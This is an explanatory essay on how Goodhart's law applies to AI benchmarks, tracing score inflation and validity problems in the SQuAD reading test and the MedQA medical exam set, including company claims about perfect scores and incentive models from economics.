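# When a benchmark score becomes the target: reading comprehension and medical AI

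## What a benchmark measures and what Goodhart's law says

In artificial intelligence (AI), a benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The items may be photographs to label, sums to work out or questions to answer. The rule turns each system's answers into a numerical score, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by that score. Benchmarks are cheap to run and easy to check, and researchers in most branches of AI have come to judge their progress by them.

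People care about a benchmark score mainly as a sign of a broader ability. Few people need a program that answers quiz questions about Wikipedia articles, but many would like one that can read. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. A benchmark with a leaderboard is a target almost by design, so a high score may not show that a program has the ability.

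The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), released in 2016, tests reading comprehension. MedQA, which followed in 2020, is a collection of questions from medical licensing exams. Scores on both have since risen steeply, and the AI Index (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, already described progress in language processing as starting to outpace the benchmarks. The meaning of these gains depends on what the tests measure.

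### Constructs, proxies and validity

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one.

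Psychologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than computer scientists. They use the word "construct" for an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Intelligence and depression are constructs, but height is not, because a ruler measures it directly. To measure a construct, the tester needs a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the construct.

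Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, explain the kinds of evidence for validity using the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s. A test has criterion validity if its scores correlate with or predict an outside outcome that the construct should affect, such as when psychiatrists diagnose depression in the people who score high on the questionnaire. It has content validity if its items represent the whole range of the construct. The questionnaire does less well here. A 1982 comparison with the nine diagnostic criteria of the time found that it captured six effectively, only partly covered changes in sleep and eating, and left out agitation. Psychologists also ask whether scores agree with other measures of the same construct (convergent validity) and are unrelated to measures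 of different ones (discriminant validity).

Older accounts treated these as separate types of validity. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that they are all evidence on one question, whether a given interpretation of the score is justified. In his view, validity belongs to the conclusion someone draws from a score, so one test can support a modest conclusion but not a more ambitious one. A high score on MedQA might be good evidence that a system can pick the right drug from a list but poor evidence that it can look after a patient.

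The conclusion also depends on who takes the test. Examiners have refined the US medical licensing exam over decades by observing how human candidates perform, and it serves as a proxy for their readiness to practise. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that it is also a proxy for an LLM's readiness. This seems right, because a medical student who passes has usually also spent years in lecture halls and on wards, gaining knowledge and experience that the exam doesn't test. A program that passes may lack both. But this argument doesn't show that exam scores are uninformative about LLMs. That is an empirical question, which Alaa and colleagues went on to examine with hospital records.

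Benchmark developers do not always check whether their benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure. Of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity, by a generous standard that accepted, for instance, an argument that the tasks came from real work. About 78% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, though nearly half of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness".

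### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they looked for a more manageable target. Each tended to choose the monetary aggregate (a particular way of counting the money in the economy) that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, recalled the episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry that a blog on central banking reposted. He wrote that some weakening was to be expected, given the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years, but he was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

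Goodhart made the remark at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the proceedings the following year. He said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when policymakers lean on it to control something. He later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, so it is a rule of thumb. The support for it comes from comparing aggregates under pressure with aggregates left alone, and anybody who applies the law to a benchmark needs a similar comparison.

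Goodhart suggested that the collapse happens because people change their behaviour when an authority changes how it controls them, since they now gain by meeting the target. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Goodhart added that officials who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation they notice by others.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar idea. He presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, and it appeared in December 1976 as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. Campbell was writing about the statistics governments use to judge their own programmes. The more people rely on such an indicator for decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

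One of Campbell's anecdotes is close to what happens in AI. In Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged schoolchildren and were paid according to the pupils' gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. In their defense, they pointed out that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators while teachers aim at general competence, but that the tests lose this value and harm the teaching once the score becomes the goal.

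Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under growing national scrutiny. Goodhart cites it as a restatement of his own idea.

The three statements differ more than their shared reputation suggests. Goodhart's concerns the link between two quantities. A central bank may count the money supply quite accurately and still find that the count no longer predicts inflation. Campbell's covers tampering with the figure itself, and also damage to the activity behind it, which Goodhart's leaves out. Strathern's is the broadest and the least careful. It gives no mechanism, and it states a tendency as a fact by saying that the measure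 "ceases" to be good. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, and Campbell wrote that the harm grows with the use. Their versions are more useful for benchmarks because they allow for a score that has lost only part of its meaning, and someone can then try to find out how much.

### SQuAD: questions about a passage

Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to be a reading test big enough to train statistical models on. Earlier collections of good comprehension questions were too small, and the large ones came from automatic procedures such as blanking out a word in a text. The team drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 most prominent in the English Wikipedia and split them into 23,215 paragraphs. They hired crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, at $9 an hour. For each paragraph, a worker spent about four minutes writing up to five questions and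 highlighting the answers in the text. The team asked workers to phrase the questions in their own words and disabled copying and pasting. This produced 107,785 question-answer pairs. The team put 80% of the articles into a training set, 10% into a development set for trying things out and 10% into a test set.

Each answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of words from the passage. An invented item shows the form:

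> *Passage:* The lighthouse at Kelder Point went dark in 1911 after a winter storm cracked its lamp room. Until masons finished the repairs two years later, the keeper's daughter rowed out each evening to hang an oil lantern on the reef.
>
> *Question:* Why did the Kelder Point light stop working?
>
> *Answer:* a winter storm

The team adopted the span rule because it makes scoring easy, but it also makes the task narrower than reading in general. The system never has to write a sentence of its own, and the passage always contains an answer. Most of the questions also don't require the reader to combine much information. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 questions by hand, they judged that 13.6% required reasoning across several sentences, while 64.1% differed from the answer sentence in grammatical structure and a third depended on recognizing a synonym.

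SQuAD has two metrics, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the accepted answers. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (P), the share of the words in the system's answer that also occur in the accepted answer, with recall (R), the share of the words in the accepted answer that the system produced:

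F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a system answers the lighthouse question with "winter storm cracked its lamp room". This answer scores 0 on exact match. F1 ignores the article in the accepted answer, which leaves two words, "winter storm". The system's answer has six words, including both of these, so precision is 2/6, recall is 2/2, and F1 is 2 × 1/3 × 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

Questions in the development and test sets have at least three human answers, and the system's score on each question is its highest F1 against any of them. If another worker had highlighted "storm cracked its lamp room", the system's answer would contain all five words, so precision would be 5/6, recall 1, and F1 about 0.91. The overall test score is the average over all questions.

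F1 treats an answer as a bag of words, ignoring their order and meaning. If the accepted answer is "three days before the vote" and a system picks out "three days after the vote" from elsewhere in the passage, it scores 0.75 even though it has the order of events backwards. Such cases may be rare, but they show that F1 is itself a proxy for correctness, even before we ask whether correct answers demonstrate reading comprehension.

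The team calculated a human score by treating the second human answer to each question as a system's answer and scoring it against the others by the same rules. On the original version of the test set, humans scored 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1, while the team's own statistical model scored 51.0% F1. For version 1.1, which researchers later competed on, the usual human figures are 82.304% exact match and 91.221% F1, which *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) also lists. These human scores measure how well one crowdworker agrees with others. Most of the disagreements in the original version were over inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

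### MedQA: choosing an answer about a patient

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, did not have to commission questions, because medical boards had been writing them for years. They gathered items from the licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, and included mock tests as well as real papers, all of them freely available online. The English part, from the US exam, has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. Almost all are vignettes, short descriptions of a patient that end in a question. In a sample of 100, only two asked for a single fact without a case. An invented example:

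> A 34-year-old woman has felt tired for three months and has gained 5 kg. She is constipated and feels cold when her colleagues are comfortable. Her pulse is 54 per minute and her skin is dry. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid-stimulating hormone and a low level of free thyroxine. Which of the following is the most appropriate treatment?
>
> (A) Methimazole; (B) Levothyroxine; (C) Propranolol; (D) Prednisone

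The answer is B. Reaching it takes two steps, because the reader must recognise an underactive thyroid without being asked for the diagnosis and then know how to treat it. The metric is accuracy, the percentage of questions the system answers correctly. Every wrong choice scores zero, whether it is dangerous or nearly right.

To stay within fair use of copyrighted material, Jin and colleagues shuffled the options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question. That leaves four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. MedQA scores are not quite comparable to exam scores, because exam candidates have one more wrong answer to rule out.

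In the original design, the system could search 18 medical textbooks supplied by the team. Two doctors checked 100 questions and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them. A search program fetched passages, and a language model read them and chose an option. The best model the team tried in 2020, BioBERT-Large, had extra training on biomedical papers and reached 36.7%. A method that simply matched words between the question, the options and the textbooks reached 36.1%. The team gave no human score, saying that candidates vary too much, from the best students, who get nearly everything right, to those who fail.

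What people take MedQA's questions to measure has changed. Jin and colleagues presented MedQA as a test of finding evidence and reasoning over it. In 2025, Alaa and colleagues described the same questions, used without the library, as a test of medical knowledge, and noted that people also take exam scores as a sign of general clinical skill.

### Two claims about a score

People who call a benchmark broken may mean either of two things, which need different evidence.

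They may mean that the score has stopped tracking performance on the test's own kind of item. A system might get 90% on SQuAD's test questions but 70% on new ones that other crowdworkers wrote about other Wikipedia passages under the same instructions. If the new questions are no harder, the published score overstates even the narrow skill of answering SQuAD questions. Researchers can check for this by writing new items and comparing the scores. The Texarkana contractors' pupils would presumably have scored lower on new items than on the original test.

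Or they may mean that the score never tracked the wider ability. A system might get 90% on both old and new vignettes and still do badly with a real patient, where it has no answer options to choose from. More new vignettes would not reveal this, so the score has to be checked against an outside criterion, such as performance on real cases. This failure can occur even if nobody has competed over the test, because a weak link between exam questions and clinical work would have been just as weak on the day the test was released.

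Goodhart's monetary targets fit neither description neatly. The chosen aggregates had moved with nominal incomes before the banks targeted them, but then that relationship broke down. Similarly, a benchmark score could start out related to the wider ability, and competition could then weaken the relationship. Showing that this had happened would require a measurement of the relationship from before the competition started, and the papers that introduced SQuAD and MedQA report none.

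## How one shared score concentrates research effort

Competition over a benchmark is usually useful at first. When many teams work on the same problem and measure their results the same way, they can quickly spot each other's good ideas and build on them. SQuAD and MedQA both went through a period like this, and people kept reporting scores on them after the most useful part was over.

### The common task method

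SQuAD's organisers followed a recipe older than SQuAD itself. The linguist Mark Liberman traces it to the speech recognition research that DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded from the mid-1980s. Researchers call it the common task method, and it has four steps:

1. The organisers publish training data, a large set of examples with the correct answers, which anybody can download.
2. They withhold a second set of examples as the test.
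3. Each team submits a system, and a program scores its answers to the test by a fixed rule.
4. The organisers publish the scores as a ranking.

For SQuAD, teams uploaded their programs to a server and the Stanford group ran them on the hidden questions, so teams could learn their scores but not read the test.

In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho tries to explain why this arrangement speeds up research. He identifies three ingredients: shared data, shared code that others can rerun, and challenge problems with a defined task. When all three take almost no effort to use, he calls the result frictionless reproducibility. A researcher can download last month's best system, confirm its reported score, change one part and see whether the score goes up. If it does, the next group starts from the improved system. Donoho describes this as a tight loop of modification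 and improvement that can draw in many scientists without anybody organising them.

Donoho also considers what happens when an ingredient is missing. If researchers share data and code but have no challenge problem, others can check the analysis, but the field has no defined problem to improve on. If they share data and a challenge but keep their code private, which he calls a proprietary-methods challenge, everyone learns who won, but other teams can't examine how the winning system works. SQuAD had all three ingredients for much of its history, whereas many of the best-known MedQA results came from companies that kept their models private.

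Having a single score matters as much as sharing it. Without one, two groups can each claim progress on "reading" and mean different things by it, and a newcomer first has to decide what counts as success. With SQuAD, a graduate student could start without making that decision. But a student whose idea improves reading in a way F1 doesn't measure has much less to show for it.

### SQuAD 1.1 from 2016 to 2020

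Rajpurkar and colleagues' own model had an F1 of 51.0%, which was easy for other teams to beat. According to the AI Index, the best F1 on version 1.1 was 67.75 in August 2016, about two months after the dataset came out. It passed the human figure of 91.22 in September 2018.

One of the early advances was BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow), which Minjoon Seo and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence released in November 2016. BiDAF kept a separate list of numbers for every word in the passage, whereas many earlier systems lost detail by squeezing the passage into a single summary before looking for the answer. It compared every passage word with every question word and used the comparisons in two directions, to find which question words mattered most to each passage word and which passage words were closest to anything in the question.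 For the invented lighthouse question in the previous section, such a system might link "stop working" to "went dark" and then look nearby for a cause. A single BiDAF model reached an F1 of 77.3 on the test set, and several models combined by voting reached 81.1.

Other researchers then built on BiDAF. In early 2018 Matthew Peters and colleagues introduced ELMo, which represents each word according to the sentence around it, so that "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". To test it on SQuAD, they added ELMo to an improved version of BiDAF, and F1 rose from 81.1 to 85.8. They could credit ELMo with the 4.7 points because they had compared the same model with and without it, on the same questions. This is an example of Donoho's loop, and it would have been much harder if each group had been writing its own reading test.

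BERT, from Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google, followed in October 2018. The team first trained it to predict hidden words in a large amount of text from books and Wikipedia, then adapted the same model to different tasks with a little extra training for each. For SQuAD, they added only two learned lists of numbers, one to score each word in the passage as the possible start of the answer and one to score it as the end. A combination of several BERT models, with extra training on trivia questions, reached an F1 of 93.2.

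Few people build systems like BiDAF today, because BERT and its successors compare words with one another throughout the model and do the job better. The AI Index reported that Google and Microsoft had both deployed BERT in their search engines. This is good evidence that the competition over SQuAD helped draw attention to a useful method, but it doesn't show that the competition produced BERT. Devlin and colleagues reported results on eleven language tasks, including SQuAD 1.1, and BERT's main idea, learning from plain text first, doesn't require reading-comprehension questions. SQuAD probably helped by giving researchers a quick way to show that the idea worked, on a test that others already trusted.

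The same record seems a weaker guide to what later gains were worth. By 2020 the best F1 on version 1.1 was 95.38, even though the Stanford group had released a harder version, SQuAD 2.0, two years earlier. The score had risen only about four points since September 2018, compared with more than 23 in the 25 months before. The later gain still seems large relative to the room left for improvement, since the shortfall from a perfect score fell from just under nine points to less than five. But it does not establish that models got better at reading, because some of it may have come from matching the habits of the crowdworkers who had highlighted the answers.

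### MedQA from 2020 to 2023

Scores on MedQA rose slowly at first. In 2020, Jin and colleagues' best model scored 36.7%, only about eight more correct answers than simple word matching. By December 2022 the best published score was around 50%, from a language model that a Stanford group had trained on biomedical papers.

The same month, Karan Singhal and colleagues at Google reported 67.6% with Flan-PaLM, a very large general-purpose language model. The 17-point jump on this test amounts to about 220 questions, far too many to put down to luck. The team also asked clinicians to judge longer answers to medical questions, and the clinicians found only 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's answers in line with scientific consensus. The figure rose to 92.6% for Med-PaLM, a version the team adapted using examples of good answers written by clinicians. So the group that set the MedQA record also found that such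 a model could be a poor source of medical answers, and fixed much of the problem with work that hardly showed up in the multiple-choice score.

Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA in May 2023. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4, which had no special medical training, and Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft had measured it at about 81% with simple prompting. This raised a real research question about whether a medical system needs a model trained for medicine or whether a strong general model is enough. In November 2023 the Microsoft group used MedQA to address it. For each test question, their program found similar questions in the training set and showed them to GPT-4 with worked solutions that GPT-4 had written. It then asked GPT-4 the test question several times, with the options in a different order each time, and took the most common answer. The method, which they called Medprompt,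 scored 90.2%.

That was a fairly convincing answer, at least for exam questions, and the shared test made it possible. People outside Google couldn't inspect Med-PaLM 2, but they could compare its published score with GPT-4's. Others could easily copy Medprompt because the team described the steps.

MedQA scores are harder to compare than SQuAD scores because SQuAD's organisers ran every entry themselves, while anyone testing a model on MedQA can download the questions and decide how to ask them. In a 2025 paper, Alaa and colleagues measured GPT-4 at 71% on MedQA items, nearly 20 points below the Medprompt figure. They used a different selection of questions and a different procedure, so both numbers may be right. But a MedQA score depends on the prompting method and the choice of questions as well as the model, and the headline number doesn't show how much each contributed.

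### How far medical research converged on exams

Alaa and colleagues also estimated how much of the field relied on tests of this kind. They searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, for open-access articles from the previous five years that evaluated large language models in clinical contexts. They found 361 and read the 100 most cited. By their count, 60% of these tested models on public benchmarks drawn from medical exams, and 40% used real hospital data. MedQA was the most common benchmark.

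The 60% is probably best taken as a rough upper figure for exams, because the appendix category that contrasts with hospital data also includes simulated conversations with patients and case studies that researchers invented. The highly cited papers show which evidence had the most influence, but they may be unlike the other 261.

Even on the higher figure, medical AI researchers never converged on one test as the teams competing on SQuAD did. Alaa and colleagues found no consensus benchmark, and they complain that much of the research used custom datasets made for a single paper. Such work has little of the benefit of a common task, because a second team has nothing to compare its results with. MedQA probably became popular because it provided one of the few scores that many groups had in common.

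### Darwin and its 660 questions

By 2026 the leading systems were answering nearly every MedQA question correctly. In September OpenEvidence, an American company whose medical question-answering service is popular with doctors, announced a model named Darwin. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, the company tested Darwin on 660 MedQA questions, and it answered all of them correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%.

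Each of the 660 questions is worth about 0.15 percentage points, so these scores imply that Claude Fable 5 missed two questions, Gemini 3.7 Flash five and GPT-5.6 Sol six.

To get a rough idea of how much such gaps mean, suppose two systems are equally good. When only one of them gets a question right, it is equally likely to be either, as with a coin toss. Darwin missed nothing, so it was the one that succeeded on every such question. The chance that the same system, whichever it is, succeeds on all *n* of these questions is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

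| System | Reported accuracy | Questions missed | Chance of so one-sided a result if the system equals Darwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 | 1 in 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 | 1 in 32 |

The result therefore gives no reason to think Darwin is better than Claude Fable 5, even at answering MedQA questions. The gap between Darwin and GPT-5.6 Sol is a little more suggestive, but a 1-in-32 result is more likely to turn up by chance when three comparisons are made instead of one. A system with a perfect score may also still make mistakes, since a model that gets 0.45% of such questions wrong in the long run has about a 5% chance of answering all 660 correctly.

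The 660 questions are a little over half of the 1,273 in Jin and colleagues' English test set, and TechTarget's report gives no reason for the difference. One possible reason is that the full set contains errors. When Google researchers had doctors recheck it in 2024, the doctors judged 7.4% of the questions unfit for testing because information was missing, the official answer was wrong or more than one answer was defensible. A model would have to reproduce the mistakes to score 100%. But removing 7.4% would still leave about 1,180 questions, so errors can't be the whole explanation. The rule for choosing the questions matters a great deal when two of them separate first place from second, and without it, outsiders can't tell whether the 660 were easier than the rest.

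Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the test, because OpenEvidence released Darwin as a research preview, open only to partner institutions and academic researchers for specific purposes. The company ran the comparison itself, on questions that have been public for years. The comparison therefore lacked two of the common task method's four steps, the withheld test and the independent scorer, and the company published the ranking as part of a product announcement.

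In a blog post quoted by TechTarget, OpenEvidence cautioned that its benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas doctors use these tools to aid their own judgement. The company considers an answer good if it helps a physician make a better decision, a standard it credits to "Feng et al. (2026)". This is probably *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), which came with a new public benchmark, Real-POCQi. The company's caveat is reasonable, and it applies equally to scores of 90% and 100%.

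### Why an old test stays in use

A test on which the best systems all score above 99% can still identify a bad system, but it can no longer rank the good ones. People keep using it partly because a multiple-choice test is easy to run and requires no patients or permission. Alaa and colleagues, who are critical of MedQA, expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models. To find out whether a model improves care, researchers have to build it into a health system, which most can't do. Many hospitals are also reluctant to share patient records because of privacy rules.

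Authors have a further reason to keep using MedQA. They have to compare a new method with older ones, and the older papers report MedQA scores. If authors switch to a better test, they must rerun every rival system on it, which may be expensive, or impossible if a company has withdrawn the old model. Reviewers are likely to ask for the MedQA score anyway. So each paper that reports MedQA gives later authors a reason to report it too, even if they all privately think the test is no longer useful.

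An exam score is useful to laboratories that build general-purpose models because people outside the field think they understand it. Doctors have taken the exam, and patients know that doctors have to pass it, but few potential customers would know how to interpret an F1 score. Alaa and colleagues think that the habit of treating language models as if they were people led researchers to adopt medical exams.

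Companies that sell medical AI have the most direct interest in these scores. In 2025 OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam, but it had used an official sample exam and left out the image questions. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE* reported the score along with the launch of a free tool that explains exam answers to medical students. System Health, another company, advertised 97.4% on MedQA, or 487 questions out of 500, which tied it with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It published its system's answers so others could check them. Readers can't compare the two companies' percentages directly, because OpenEvidence used a different set of 660 questions.

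OpenEvidence's statements over the summer of 2026 show how the incentive depends on the result. In June *Nature Medicine* published a study that compared OpenEvidence and a rival medical tool, UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general-purpose models did better on MedQA and HealthBench, a test of free-text medical answers. OpenEvidence responded that the benchmarks were "clearly ill-equipped" to judge tools like its own, as TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI* reported, and complained that the researchers had neglected the risk that models had seen the questions in training. JMIR, a medical publisher, reported that the company also asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the paper.

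In July a product from Doximity, a competitor of OpenEvidence, came first on NOHARM, a benchmark that scores models on how much their advice could harm patients. In comments to Fortune (2026), OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, dismissed the study as not even peer-reviewed. In a press release that month, OpenEvidence (2026) wrote that the NOHARM results "should be taken with a grain of salt", while promoting a finding from the same project about how often doctors chose its product.

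In September the company advertised Darwin's results on MedQA, NOHARM and a professional version of HealthBench. Some of its earlier objections may well have been right, since leaked questions are a real problem for MedQA and testing a model alone misses how doctors use it. But those objections apply just as much when the company's own model comes first.

The announcement also shows which numbers attract attention. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* lists Darwin's score on MedXpertQA, a harder set of medical questions, as 72.8%. Darwin missed more than a quarter of those questions, so the test left far more room to distinguish strong systems. Yet the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review put the perfect MedQA score in its headline (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical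 AI benchmark*). A company that quietly dropped MedQA from its announcements would give up that kind of coverage, and some buyers might assume it had something to hide.

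## Why pushing up a score can separate it from ability

A company that profits from a high MedQA score has a reason to raise it by the cheapest method. Some methods also make the system better at medicine, but others raise only the score. A simple model shows how the score and medical ability can diverge, even when nobody is gaming the test.

Write a system's score as

S = C + E

C is the system's ability and E is everything else that moves the score. E includes luck with the particular questions, practice with the answer format, errors in the answer key and cues that reveal the answer. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, which amounts to assuming that E is zero.

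### Choosing the highest scorer

Suppose C and E vary independently across the systems on a leaderboard, each following a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Their standard deviations, which measure how widely the values spread, are 1 for C and 0.5 for E. Squaring a standard deviation gives the variance, and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of S is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Ability supplies 1/1.25 of this, or 80%. With normal distributions, the same fraction gives the ability to expect behind a score:

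expected C = 0.8 × S

For a system that scores 2.5, the best estimate is therefore an ability of 2.0 and an E of 0.5. This gap between score and ability appears even without cheating, because the top-scoring systems tend to have both high ability and good luck.

The score is still a good guide to ability here, with a correlation of 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. If we pick two systems at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher ability about 85% of the time.

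Now suppose every team adopts the same good methods. The systems become closer in ability, so the standard deviation of C falls to 0.2, while E varies as much as before. The correlation drops to 0.2/√(0.04 + 0.25), or about 0.37, and the higher-scoring of two systems is the more able one only about 62% of the time. In a field of 100 such systems, the winner would score about 1.35 on average, and only about 0.19 of that would come from ability.

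The test hasn't changed, but a correlation also depends on which systems are compared, and it tends to be low when they are nearly equal. MedQA can therefore still identify a weak system but can't rank Darwin against Claude Fable 5.

### Spending effort where the score moves

Selection leaves each system as it was, but developers also change their systems to score higher. Suppose a week of an engineer's time can raise C by 0.1 or E by 0.3. A developer who is paid by the score will spend the week on E. After ten weeks the score is up by 3.0 and ability is unchanged, whereas ten weeks on C would have raised both by 1.0. The developer needn't be dishonest or even know this is happening, because a team that tries many changes and keeps the ones that raise the score will drift towards raising E.

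The developer chooses whichever kind of work raises the score faster. If a new method would raise C by 0.5 a week, the same developer, still caring only about the score, would work on ability. Goodhart's law may therefore matter little when a benchmark is new and large real improvements are available, and matter more once they run out. SQuAD's history fits this pattern but doesn't prove it.

Customers could also change the developer's choice by rewarding ability directly. With the original numbers, though, the developer would switch to C only if customers gave each point of ability more than two points' worth of reward on top of its effect on the score.

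The damage also depends on how many developers do this. If every developer adds 3.0 to E, the ranking stays the same and the correlation remains 0.89, so the benchmark can still show which system is better. But every score overstates ability by 3.0. If a random half of developers do it, the correlation falls to about 0.53.

### The multitask model

Economists have studied this problem in employment. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

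In the model, the teacher decides how much effort to put into basic skills, which the test measures, and into higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Effort has a personal cost, and an hour on one task may make an hour on the other more tiring. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. If the measurement contains no random error, the best rate works out as

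α = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the school of an extra hour on basic skills, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on thinking, and d is the number of hours of thinking that each extra hour of basic skills displaces. (Random error lowers the rate further, because a cautious worker has to be compensated for risky pay.)

If both kinds of teaching are worth 1 and each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus is 0.5. If teaching thinking is worth 3, the formula gives −0.5, so the school should penalise higher test scores. But if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, d is negative and the best bonus is above 1. Whether a strong incentive does harm therefore depends largely on d. People who disagree about benchmarks often disagree about d, though they seldom say so. BERT raised scores on eleven language tasks at once, which suggests that in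 2018 good work on SQuAD displaced little other useful work and may have helped it.

Holmström and Milgrom also describe a case where the best bonus is zero. A contractor renovating a house can finish on time, which the owner can measure, and pay attention to detail, which the owner can't. The contractor cares only about total effort and is happy to do a certain amount for a flat fee. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes speed the better-paid use of every hour, so the contractor abandons detail, without which the job is worthless. With a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task and will follow the owner's wishes. Removing the bonus works only if the contractor is willing to do decent work without one.

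In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a variant he calls manipulation, which is closer to the position of an AI developer. The worker can raise the measure through real work or through a second activity that is worthless to the employer. For illustration, suppose each activity costs the worker half the square of the effort spent on it. A worker paid at rate α then puts effort α into each. The real work is worth α and the two efforts together cost α², which leaves a net value of α − α². Raising the rate from 0 to 0.5 increases the net value from 0 to its maximum of 0.25, but raising it further to the full rate of 1 brings the net value back to 0.

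Holmström gives Atlanta's public schools as an example of strong incentives going wrong. An investigation found that there was cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. He adds that the wider debate is less about cheating than about problems such as teaching to the test.

Unlike a job, a benchmark has no employer who sets the rate of reward. The reward for a high score comes from customers, investors, reviewers and journalists, so the people who run the test can't halve it. They can, however, choose how much each question counts. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts the multitask model to this choice. In the simplest version of the result, a question should count for more if improving on it has more social value, if laboratories can improve on it more easily, and if its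 results are less noisy. Most benchmarks weight all questions equally.

Haupt and colleagues applied the rule to a standard collection of general tests. They estimated cost and noise from two families of small open models, EvoLM (4 billion parameters) and PolyPythias (410 million), and took social value from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to help with or take over. By that standard, other items ranked above the mathematics benchmarks. The ranking would probably change if scientists or patients had answered the survey, and Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that workers' preferences are only part of social welfare. But equal weighting also implies a judgement about value, which benchmark developers rarely defend.

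### Four ways a measure can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four by their cause.

The selection example showed *regressional* Goodhart, in which selecting for an imperfect score also selects for E. Suppose a laboratory trains 20 versions of a model, each of which would answer 90% of MedQA-style questions correctly in the long run, and reports only the best result on the 1,273 test questions. If the versions make their mistakes independently, that result will average about 91.6%. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how much of the variation is error can correct for it, as with the factor of 0.8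 above. The correction gives a better estimate of each system's ability but can't fix the ranking, since multiplying every score by 0.8 leaves the order unchanged.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the score moves into a range where its old relationship with ability no longer holds. Among weak systems, a higher MedQA score probably reflects more medical knowledge. But a system that already answers every sound question correctly can raise its score only by matching the official answers to the defective questions that doctors found in the test set. *Embedded Agency* warns that this variant is harder to anticipate because the relationship can change sharply.

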